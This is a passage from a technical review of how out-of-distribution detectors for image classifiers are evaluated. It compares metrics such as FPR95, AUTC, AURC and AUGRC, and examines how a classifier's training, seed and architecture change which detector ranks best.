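| Metric (%) | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, inliers positive (lower is better) | 45.6 | 25.5 |
| AUPR, outliers positive | 89.9 | 93.6 |
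| AUROC | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| AUPR, inliers positive | 89.7 | 89.0 |

ODIN cuts FPR95 by almost half, but AUROC rises by only about a point and one of the AUPR values falls. ODIN seems to have lowered the scores of the most unusual-looking inliers while slightly worsening the ranking of the most ordinary-looking outliers. Liang and colleagues also chose ODIN's settings to minimise this version of FPR95 on held-out images.

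If that explanation is right, ODIN should score worse on FPR95 when outliers are the positive class. Henriksson and colleagues calculated FPR95 this way in 2022, also with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives maximum softmax probability first and ODIN second.

| Network | AUROC (%) | FPR95, outliers positive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 / 87.4 | 57.2 / 55.8 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 / 86.5 | 59.7 / 61.0 |
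| Wide residual network, 28 layers | 87.6 / 89.1 | 46.3 / 48.1 |
| Wide residual network, 40 layers | 86.5 / 87.8 | 58.1 / 62.9 |

ODIN has the better AUROC on all four networks but the worse FPR95 on three of them. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two papers also used different training and tuning. Some of the ordinary-looking outliers are probably Tiny ImageNet's cats and dogs. If so, ODIN's results are worse partly because it recognises familiar classes.

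A paper that reports only AUROC and one version of FPR95 can therefore miss a weakness at the other end of the ranking. Reporting both versions would reveal it and requires no new experiments.

### What a score histogram adds

All the metrics so far depend only on the order of the scores and, for precision, on the class ratio, so they do not show how far apart the scores are. Henriksson and colleagues (2019) recommend showing this by plotting the scores of inliers and outliers as two histograms on the same axis. Their framework also includes the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve and the risk-coverage curve, which shows how often the classifier is wrong on the inputs the system accepts.

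Their driving experiment shows why. An autoencoder separated both fog and city scenes from sunny highways with an AUROC of 1. AUPR, TPR05 and P95 were also 1 for both, and FNR95 was 0, so by these metrics the two kinds of outlier are equally easy to detect. Only the histograms show that the city scenes lie closer to the inliers.

The gap matters if inlier scores change after deployment. A different camera or a lower sun might raise the scores of ordinary highway scenes. A small rise could make them overlap with the scores of the city scenes, while those of the foggy scenes remain separate. The experiment did not include such a change, so the histogram suggests a possible weakness but does not measure it.

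Histograms also help to find the cause of errors, because they show which range of scores to inspect, while the AUROC does not. In the VGG16 test, where the AUROC was 0.857, the scores of many outliers overlapped with those of the inliers, as Henriksson and colleagues expected from the shared classes. They suggested inspecting the outliers that scored below 0.4 to find out why the detector missed them.

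This comparison of fog and city is fair because both tests use the same detector and the same unit, negative log-likelihood. Histograms from different detectors are harder to compare. An energy gap of 5 and a probability gap of 0.5 have no common unit, and stretching the axis can make either look larger.

### Can the gap be a metric?

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual metrics take too little account of the choice of threshold. It proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises poor separation between the scores of inliers and outliers. The PyTorch-OOD library now includes AUTC (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*).

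AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the false positive rate and the false negative rate over all thresholds in that range:

AUTC = ½ [∫₀¹ FPR(t) dt + ∫₀¹ FNR(t) dt].

Lower is better, and the value is 0 if every inlier scores 0 and every outlier scores 1. It is also the average error rate when the threshold is drawn uniformly at random.

The integrals have a simple solution. An inlier with score s is a false positive at every threshold from 0 to s, so it contributes s to the first integral. An outlier with score s is a false negative at every threshold from s to 1, so it contributes 1 − s to the second. If m_in and m_out are the mean scores of the two groups, then

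AUTC = ½ [m_in + (1 − m_out)] = ½ [1 − (m_out − m_in)].

AUTC is therefore a rescaled difference between two means, and does not measure how spread out the scores are or how much they overlap.

AUTC can therefore favor a detector that separates inliers from outliers less well. Suppose detector C gives every inlier a score of 0.45 and every outlier 0.55. Detector D gives 90% of inliers 0 and the rest 1, and gives 90% of outliers 1 and the rest 0. C separates the groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, while D's is 0.90. But C's AUTC is 0.45 and D's is 0.10, and since lower is better, D looks better on AUTC.

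One reason to prefer D is that it performs equally well at almost any threshold. C works only if the threshold falls in a narrow window, and a shift of slightly more than 0.1 in the inlier scores would make it fail. However, people don't usually choose thresholds at random. If they set the threshold just above the scores of known inliers, C makes no errors as long as its scores stay stable. Whether 0.1 is a narrow gap depends on how much the scores vary in use, which AUTC does not measure.

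A more serious objection is that AUTC depends on how the scores are scaled. Energies and Mahalanobis distances do not lie between 0 and 1, so someone has to convert them. PyTorch-OOD subtracts the lowest score in the test and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The nine scores from the first worked example show what this does:

| Scores | AUROC | FPR95, outliers positive | AUTC |
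|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 40% | 0.351 |
| Rescaled by minimum and maximum | 0.825 | 40% | 0.309 |
| Highest outlier changed from 0.80 to 8, then rescaled | 0.825 | 40% | 0.369 |

In the last row, the detector gives an even higher score to an outlier that it already ranked highest. Its AUTC gets worse because this extreme score stretches the scale and pushes all the others together.

The same problem can affect the comparison the histogram was useful for. Suppose sunny scenes have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, city scenes from 20 to 30 and foggy scenes from 40 to 240. Every foggy scene is farther from the inliers than every city scene. But rescaling the scores separately for each test gives an AUTC of 0.17 for the city and 0.22 for fog, which makes fog look harder to detect. Dividing all scores by 240 in both tests gives 0.46 for the city and 0.22 for fog, which matches the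 order in the histogram.

Rescaling can even affect the ROC curve. PyTorch-OOD rescales the scores, then computes the curve at 1,000 thresholds. If one outlier scored several thousand times higher than everything else, all the other scores would fall between the same two thresholds, and the curve would no longer reflect their order. An exact calculation avoids this by using every distinct score as a threshold.

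AUTC is most useful when the score scale is fixed before the test and has the same meaning throughout, for example when one detector is tested on several kinds of outlier. It is a poor basis for ranking detectors that produce different kinds of score, because the way the scores are converted to a common scale can determine which detector ranks first. A more direct way to test whether a threshold will work on new data is to set it on one sample of inliers and measure both error rates on new inliers and outliers, including inliers recorded under slightly different conditions.

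## How is a detector judged together with the classifier it protects?

Zhu and colleagues argued that a detector should also flag inliers the classifier gets wrong, but the usual metrics count these flags as false alarms. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that most papers on out-of-distribution detection give catching the classifier's errors as their purpose, but instead test whether the detector can tell two datasets apart.

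### Building a risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve evaluates the classifier and the detector as one system. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. An accepted outlier from a new class always counts as an error. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010).

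The nine invented scores from the first worked example can serve again. Suppose the classifier gets four of the five inliers right and misclassifies the one that scores 0.60. The system starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it step by step:

| Accept if score is at most | Newly accepted | Errors / accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Correct inlier | 0 / 1 | 11% | 0% |
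| 0.05 | Correct inlier | 0 / 2 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.10 | Correct inlier | 0 / 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.20 | Outlier | 1 / 4 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.30 | Correct inlier | 1 / 5 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.45 | Outlier | 2 / 6 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.60 | Misclassified inlier and outlier | 4 / 8 | 89% | 50% |
| 0.80 | Outlier | 5 / 9 | 100% | 56% |

The AUROC for these scores was 0.825, and most of the loss came from the inlier at 0.60, which scored higher than two of the outliers. Now that this inlier counts as an error, its high score helps. The failure AUROC treats all five errors as the positive class. They outscore the four correct inliers in 19 of 20 pairs, so the failure AUROC is 0.95.

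### Two areas under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AURC of about 0.22. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for any method meant to catch a classifier's errors.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to the errors that the system accepts first. Suppose a test has N inputs and the k-th one accepted is an error. It adds 1/k to the risk when the system accepts k inputs, 1/(k + 1) when it accepts one more, and so on, so its contribution to AURC is

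(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N).

With 10,000 inputs, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one halfway down the list.

The proposed alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. This "generalised risk" is the probability that a random input is both accepted and misclassified. At a threshold of 0.30 in the example, it is 1/9 rather than 1/5. An error ranked first now counts only twice as much as one ranked halfway down, and the area for the example is 0.17.

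AUGRC also has a simple formula. If q is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right, with outliers counted as errors, then

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × q(1 − q) + ½(1 − q)².

Only the second term remains when the detector is perfect. For the nine inputs, q is 4/9 and the failure AUROC is 0.95, which again gives 0.17.

A small example shows how the two areas can disagree. A classifier gets eight of ten inputs right, and two detectors rank the inputs differently:

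| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the two errors in the order of acceptance | 1st and 10th | 4th and 6th |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Detector E orders the inputs slightly better overall, but its AURC is twice as high because of the single error in first place.

Someone building a safety-critical system might agree with the AURC result here, since detector E's most trusted answer is wrong. Henriksson and colleagues had a similar concern when they proposed FNR95. But in practice, the most trusted "errors" are often faults in the test data. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC gave a better score to the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Contaminated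 outlier sets should cause the same problem, because a correctly recognised cat from Tiny ImageNet counts as an error among the most trusted answers.

The choice between AURC and AUGRC also matters on larger tests. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scoring methods on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. Both rankings stayed stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so chance in the test data probably doesn't explain the changes.

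### Catching errors and catching outliers favour different detectors

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors on ordinary test images, on known classes under covariate shift, and on new classes. These are some of their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, given as AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Test inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
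| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as outliers | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 with SVHN as outliers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis method is better on two of the three outlier sets but worse at finding the classifier's mistakes on known classes. Across all the datasets tested, which include wildlife photographs and tissue scans, no method from the literature consistently beat the softmax baselines.

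The last three rows are hard to compare with each other because AURC depends on how many outliers the test contains. If a share e of the inputs are errors, even a perfect detector has an AURC of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The SVHN test has 26,032 outliers and about 8,250 correctly classified inliers, so a perfect detector would score about 417. It would score about 189 on the CIFAR-10 test, which has 10,000 outliers. Most of the difference between 238 and 456 therefore comes from the size of the outlier sets.

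Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can put maximum softmax probability at a disadvantage. When a classifier is very confident, standard 32-bit precision rounds many different confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of images. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, a larger improvement over this baseline than those reported for many new methods.

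Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used AURC and AUGRC to rank 22 scores. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, each on four inlier datasets and with five seeds per training method. They tested errors and outliers separately, ranking correctly classified inliers against misclassified ones in one test and against outliers from six datasets in the other.

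Different scores did best on the two tests. Scores based on softmax probabilities, including maximum softmax probability, were best at finding the classifier's mistakes on both architectures. On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were best at detecting near outliers, and geometric scores such as CTM, which is based on cosine similarity, were best at detecting far ones. A deployed system will receive both misclassified inliers and outliers, and separate tests cannot show which detector would do best on the mixture.

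Once the misclassified inliers are removed, the outliers are the only errors left in the outlier test, so the failure AUROC in the formula above is the ordinary AUROC on the remaining images. Detectors that share a classifier also have the same q, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as this AUROC does. AURC can rank them differently because it gives extra weight to the first errors.

The rankings can still differ from the usual AUROC rankings for two reasons. First, the usual AUROC includes misclassified inliers, and removing them reversed the order of GradNorm and maximum softmax probability in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Second, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose some training settings separately for each score, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the networks. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, for example, maximum softmax probability used a network trained with dropout,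 which randomly switches off units during training, while CTM used one trained without it.

They checked their results against FPR95, and the winner by AUGRC stayed in the leading group by FPR95 in 83% of 48 comparisons. But the leading groups were larger under FPR95, averaging 4.1 members instead of 2.5, which makes it easier to stay in one.

### Reading single points off the curve

An area averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Henriksson and colleagues (2019) therefore also proposed two metrics that each describe one point, and Henriksson and colleagues (2022) added a third. All three are levels of coverage, so higher is better:

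- CBPL, the coverage breakpoint at performance level, is the highest coverage at which the system is as accurate on the inputs it accepts as the classifier was on the inliers alone.
- CBFAD, the coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection, is the highest coverage at which the system accepts no outliers.
- Cov10 is the highest coverage at which no more than 10% of the accepted inputs are errors.

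The 2019 test of maximum softmax probability on VGG16 used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.857, the CBPL was 0.2264 and the CBFAD was 0. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9%, and the CBPL means that the system could accept only 22.64% of the 20,000 images, or 4,528, to match that accuracy. About 4,160 of these were correct, out of the 9,190 images that the classifier could have answered correctly. The system therefore had to reject more than half of its correct answers, which is hard to guess from the AUROC.

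The CBFAD of 0 is less informative. It means that at least one outlier had the lowest score in the test, perhaps tied with inliers, so any threshold that accepted an image would also accept an outlier. A single image, such as one of Tiny ImageNet's cats, can cause this. Rounding could also cause it by giving several images a confidence of exactly one.

### The highest coverage a perfect system could reach

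These metrics also depend on the proportions of the test set. Suppose a test has n inliers and m outliers, the classifier's accuracy on the inliers is a, and the accepted inputs must have an accuracy of at least p. If the system accepts T inputs, at least pT of them must be correct. But only an inputs in the whole test can be correct (a times n), so T is at most an/p. Therefore

coverage ≤ an / (p(n + m)).

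For CBPL, the required accuracy p equals a, so the ceiling is n/(n + m), the share of inliers in the test. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, the ceiling is 50%, so the 2019 result of 22.64% is a little under half of what a perfect detector would achieve.

For Cov10, p is 0.9. With sets of equal size, the ceiling is 52.8% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 55.6% for one with 100% accuracy.

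Several values in the 2022 paper are above these ceilings. Its tests used the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, and 10,000 outliers each time. These are the five results with a CBPL above 50%:

| Network | Outliers | Detector | CBPL (%) | Cov10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | SVHN | ODIN | 51.95 | 55.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random noise | ODIN | 51.75 | 54.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random noise | Maximum softmax probability | 51.93 | 56.96 |
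| Wide residual network, 28 layers | Random noise | ODIN | 52.90 | 56.66 |
| Wide residual network, 28 layers | Random noise | Maximum softmax probability | 51.77 | 56.51 |
| Ceiling for a perfect classifier and detector | | | 50.00 | 55.56 |

All five CBPL values are impossible under the stated definition, and so are three of the Cov10 values. Henriksson and colleagues explain coverage above 50% by saying that the detector rejected some misclassified inliers as well as most outliers. This cannot explain the CBPL values. Rejecting misclassified inliers lets the system accept some outliers in their place while keeping the required accuracy, but the total number of samples accepted still cannot exceed n.

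A lower accuracy requirement or fewer outliers could produce such values, but the paper describes neither. The calculation must have differed from the description, so the paper's other coverage values are uncertain too.

Comparisons within a test may still be useful if the same calculation produced all the values. On DenseNet-121 with Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a higher CBPL than maximum softmax probability (43.34% against 37.98%) but a lower Cov10 (49.25% against 50.14%). The choice of detector would then depend on how many errors the system is allowed to make.

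Henriksson and colleagues introduced Cov10 because CBPL penalises more accurate classifiers. For example, a system that gets 93% of its accepted inputs right meets CBPL's requirement if its classifier was 92% accurate, but must reject more inputs if its classifier was 95% accurate. Cov10 avoids this by using the same error rate for every classifier.

CBFAD has the same ceiling as CBPL, n/(n + m), because the system can accept at most all the inliers and nothing else. In the driving experiment, the autoencoder had a CBFAD of 0.50 for fog and 0.62 for city streets, which makes the city look easier to detect. But the fog test had 788 inliers and 787 outliers, and the city test had 788 inliers and 488 outliers:

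788 / (788 + 787) = 0.50 and 788 / (788 + 488) = 0.62.

Each value is the maximum possible for its test, so the detector was perfect in both. The city value is higher only because there were fewer city images, although the histograms show that the city scenes were closer to the inliers than the foggy scenes were. The share of inliers accepted before the first outlier is 100% in both tests, so reporting it would remove the problem.

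### Does a combined measure credit the detector with the classifier's work?

The objection to the error rates of Zhu and colleagues applies to these measures too: a better classifier improves them even if the detector stays the same. The effect can be very large. Jaeger and colleagues report the accuracy and failure AUROC of maximum softmax probability on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last column applies the AUGRC formula to those figures:

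| Network | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 0.061 |
| Vision transformer | 91.6 | 90.3 | 0.011 |

If the vision transformer had the same failure AUROC as VGG-13, its AUGRC would still be 0.013. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the classifier, and a paper that proposed a new detector along with a new network could easily credit the detector instead.

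Leaving the classifier out causes a different problem when a method changes how the network trains, because this changes which inputs the network gets wrong and therefore which errors the detector has to find. Suppose one method produces a classifier with 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90. Another lowers the accuracy to 85%, but the extra errors are easy to detect, so its failure AUROC is 0.95. The second method has the better failure AUROC but the worse AUGRC, at 0.018 compared with 0.006 for the first.

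Jaeger and colleagues found a real case with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. The original paper reported a higher failure AUROC for ConfidNet than for a baseline that runs the classifier many times with dropout and averages the softmax outputs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that result, but found that the dropout baseline made the classifier more accurate. The baseline's AURC (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) was 67.0 on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet, and 5.23 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.32. The CIFAR-10 gap is small, but neither result supports choosing ConfidNet.

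The objection matters little for post-hoc detectors that share a classifier and a test set, because differences in AUGRC then come only from the ranking. For this reason, Henriksson and colleagues (2019) require all detectors within a test to use the same network. For methods that change the training, readers need a combined measure to see which system makes fewer undetected errors, but papers should also report accuracy and failure AUROC to show where an improvement comes from.

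The classifier's accuracy still affects the score after misclassified inliers are removed. Jaeger and colleagues remove them from tests with new classes so that these tests concentrate on the outliers, but a less accurate classifier then leaves fewer inliers in the test. With 9,000 inliers before removal and 10,000 outliers, a perfect detector has an AURC of 0.193 if the classifier is 90% accurate and 0.231 if it is 75% accurate. Jaeger and colleagues want the classifier's accuracy to affect the result, but the size of the penalty depends on how many outliers the experimenter happened to include. A paper that reports AURC or AUGRC therefore also needs to give the number of outliers and of inliers left in the test.

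## How much does the training of the classifier change the result?

Even when post-hoc detectors share a classifier, their results depend on that particular classifier. Training the same architecture again gives different weights, and so different logits and features, even if the new network has the same test accuracy. Four studies measured how much this can change a detector's score. All found large effects, but they disagree about whether detection improves with the classifier's accuracy.

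### Networks with almost the same accuracy

Henriksson and colleagues (2022) trained four networks (VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two wide residual networks) on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They saved the weights after every tenth epoch, along with the best version, which gave them 21 versions of each network. They ran the detectors maximum softmax probability, ODIN and OpenMax on every version. OpenMax replaces the softmax with a function that includes a probability for "unknown". The study extends one they presented in 2019, which used one fewer detector and two fewer outlier datasets.

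With Tiny ImageNet as outliers, AUROC rose roughly linearly with test accuracy, as it had in 2019. With SVHN, only the lowest AUROC values rose steadily with accuracy, and with random noise there was no clear pattern. Between versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC differed by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on SVHN. Henriksson and colleagues suspected that the settings of ODIN and OpenMax suited some versions badly, though results also varied for maximum softmax probability, which has no settings.

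These spreads combine results from four architectures and three detectors, so they are larger than the effect of a few more epochs on one detector and one network. Architecture alone accounts for much of the variation. With the most accurate version of each network, ODIN's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 83.5% on the 28-layer wide residual network to 97.2% on DenseNet-121.

Further training made VGG16 a better classifier but much worse at detecting random noise. On its most accurate version, ODIN had an AUROC of 5.5%, which means that it rated nearly every noise image as more familiar than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. On the 28-layer network, ODIN scored 99.8%. VGG16 did not have this problem earlier in training, when its accuracy was between 85% and 92%. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting.

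### Changing only the seed

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski changed one part of the training at a time. They trained a ResNet (usually with 152 layers) on CIFAR-10, and a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, on CIFAR-100. The outliers came from SVHN and whichever CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on. They tested seven detectors, including two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of training examples around an input with the density around its neighbours.

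The smallest change to the training was a different seed. Over ten seeds, the ResNet's accuracy averaged 92.73% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. With SVHN as outliers, KNN's AUROC averaged 76.84%, but its best and worst seeds were 50 points apart. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, KNN scored at most 50% on its worst seed, which is no better than guessing.

The table shows the gap in AUROC points between the best and worst seeds. Its last column is for BERT, a pre-trained language model that Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned eight times to classify news articles as world affairs, sport or business. Articles about science and technology were the outliers. BERT's accuracy averaged 97.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

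| Detector | ResNet, SVHN | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, SVHN | BERT, science news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.3 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 35.7 |
| Maximum logit | 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| Energy | 4.8 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.4 | 8.3 |
| KNN | 50.0 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| LOF, Euclidean distance | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

Szyc and colleagues conclude that someone could put the detectors in almost any order by choosing the seed. On SVHN, KNN did come first with one seed and last with another. But the conclusion doesn't hold for near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, energy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability took the first three places, in that order, with all ten seeds.

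The random choice of test images explains very little of this. Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 outliers at random from a larger pool 100 times, and no detector's AUROC varied by more than 1.5 points.

The best method also depends on the metric. Maximum softmax probability had the highest average AUROC on SVHN. But in the supplement by Szyc and colleagues, LOF with Euclidean distance had a much higher true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95% (37.7% compared with 25.5%), although its results ranged over 50 points.

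Stopping the training at a different epoch can have a similar effect. Szyc and colleagues evaluated the networks after every epoch. Late in training, the accuracy hardly changed, but with SVHN as outliers, the AUROC of every detector kept fluctuating, enough that the ranking depended on the epoch at which training stopped. With the other CIFAR dataset as outliers, the curves were much flatter and the ranking stayed the same.

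Another experiment merged the training and test images of each inlier dataset and split them again in ten different ways. For MobileNet with SVHN as outliers, every detector's AUROC varied by more than 10 points across the splits. Most papers keep the official split, so this variation matters less for published comparisons than for anyone who collects a dataset and has to split it.

### Why detection can change when accuracy does not

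Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the detector having a harder task than the classifier. The classifier only has to learn boundaries between the known classes, while a feature-based detector such as KNN or Mahalanobis has to estimate the distribution of the inliers' features in about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class.

The network's last layer computes the logits as z = Wf + b, where f is the feature vector and W has one row per class. With ten classes and 2,000 features, W has at most ten independent rows, so f can move in at least 1,990 independent directions without changing any logit. Two training runs can therefore classify every image the same way but arrange the images differently along those directions, which affect the KNN and Mahalanobis scores.

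In a toy version with two features, the classifier uses only the first. Cats lie near (−1, 0) and dogs near (1, 0). If one training run puts a picture of an airplane at (1, 3), its nearest training example is about three units away and KNN can flag it. If another run puts the airplane at (1, 0), it lies among the dogs and KNN can't tell it apart from them. The classifier's accuracy and its confidence on the airplane picture are the same in both runs.

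This fits the ResNet results, where detectors that use logits were far more stable than the rest, but not the others. On MobileNet with SVHN, the logit-based detectors varied more than LOF. On BERT, maximum softmax probability was the least stable detector and Mahalanobis was the most stable.

More generally, accuracy depends only on where the network puts inliers, and ordinary training includes no outliers. A third run could put the airplane at (0, 0), on the boundary between cats and dogs, where the classifier's confidence would be low. Maximum softmax probability would then detect the airplane, which it missed in the other two runs, with no change in accuracy. Logit-based detectors avoid one source of variation, but their results still depend on where the network puts outliers.

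### Is a 50-point spread typical?

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark provides a check on these figures because Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier three times. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve, and its accuracy averaged 95.06%. The table gives the average AUROC and its standard deviation across runs.

| Detector | Szyc, CIFAR-100 outliers | Zhang, near outliers | Szyc, SVHN outliers | Zhang, far outliers |
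|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| Maximum logit | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 91.10 ± 0.89 |
| Energy | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| KNN | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |

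KNN's standard deviation is about a hundred times larger in the SVHN column than in the far column. The two columns are not quite comparable, because Zhang and colleagues average over four far datasets, including SVHN. But if KNN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 14.89 points on SVHN and stayed constant on the other three, the average would still have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

Three runs are also too few to detect occasional failures reliably. If one seed in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no failure. The averages on near outliers are better evidence, because they rule out the possibility that KNN usually worked for Szyc and colleagues and occasionally failed. KNN averaged 64.27 over their ten seeds with a range of 24.13, so no seed can have scored above 86.0, while Zhang and colleagues averaged 90.64 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet together.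 The logit-based detectors score about the same in both studies. The features of Szyc and colleagues' ResNet seem to have suited KNN and Mahalanobis poorly with every seed.

Other results from Szyc and colleagues support this. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, KNN scored between 86 and 89 on three other ResNets. In the experiment with ten data splits, it averaged 82, and its range on SVHN was 12 points instead of 50. They say they changed only the split, but the ResNet's accuracy was 94.4%, almost two points higher than in the seed experiment. Random splits of the same size should not make that much difference, so something else about the training probably changed too.

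The 50-point spread therefore seems to come from one training recipe rather than from KNN in general. The published details are not enough to tell which part of the recipe caused it. The networks differed in depth, learning-rate schedule and when training stopped. Szyc and colleagues stopped once the training loss had gone ten epochs without reaching a new low. Zhang and colleagues used validation images to choose the best version of each network, which may have avoided some final epochs that happened to be bad.

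Even so, results in OpenOOD v1.5 vary enough between runs to matter. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 2.40 points for Mahalanobis and 4.83 for the Gram-matrix detector. For OpenGAN, which trains an extra network as the detector, it was 15.51 on far outliers. By comparison, the best detector in the first version of OpenOOD led the second-best by between 0.1 and 2.5 points in each of eight groups of tests, as Szyc and colleagues point out. A later section covers how many runs it takes to establish such a lead.

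### "ResNet" does not identify a classifier

Many papers describe their classifier in a word or two, such as "ResNet", a name that covers networks from 18 layers to more than 150. The usual designs are also made for large photographs, so anyone who trains one on CIFAR's 32 × 32 images has to adapt it, for example by using smaller filters, shrinking the image fewer times or changing the number of layers. Szyc and colleagues found no clear guidelines for this, and public implementations differ.

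They trained three public implementations of a ResNet with 101 or 110 layers on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment, they trained their usual ResNet with different kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images), including coarse dropout, which blanks out rectangles in the picture, and mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels. The figures are AUROC in percent, with SVHN as outliers.

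| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation 1 | 94.50 | 89.44 | 88.99 | 91.29 | 92.54 |
| Implementation 2 | 93.64 | 85.32 | 80.05 | 90.07 | 93.61 |
| Implementation 3 | 92.91 | 76.60 | 70.13 | 89.69 | 88.94 |
| Usual ResNet, coarse dropout | 89.27 | 85.59 | 87.68 | 60.26 | 61.16 |
| Usual ResNet, mixup | 89.41 | 88.62 | 51.27 | 89.25 | 84.39 |

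Each row seems to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to the seed. Maximum logit drops 19 points between the first implementation and the third, far more than its 4.8-point variation over ten seeds. KNN differs by less than five points between implementations, which a change of seed could easily produce.

The last two rows show most clearly why a classifier should not be judged by its accuracy. The two networks differ in accuracy by at most 0.14 points. With coarse dropout, the logit-based detectors beat the feature-based ones by about 25 points. With mixup, Mahalanobis comes first, maximum logit is close to guessing, and the energy score has an AUROC of 29%, so it usually ranks an outlier as more familiar than an inlier.

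Naming the exact architecture is not enough either. Krumpl and colleagues used 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways, so the architecture and the inlier dataset stayed fixed. Some were trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Others were trained with various kinds of augmentation, more elaborate schedules, or contrastive learning, which first teaches the network to give similar pictures similar features.

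They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and divided the eight outlier datasets into four groups: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes) and synthetic. In an analysis of variance, the outlier group accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector was second at 21%, far more than either the network or the detector accounted for on its own.

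The interaction measures how much the effect of training differs from one detector to another. It is the part that matters for rankings, because a training method that changed every detector's AUROC by the same amount would leave their order unchanged. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

Several detectors, including ReAct and two methods that prune or rescale features, ASH and SCALE, performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues infer that researchers developed these methods on that network and fitted them to its characteristics. Training with mixup and similar techniques compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so a rule such as ReAct's limit on large feature values no longer works as intended. This may also be why the maximum logit and energy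 methods failed on the network that Szyc and colleagues trained with mixup.

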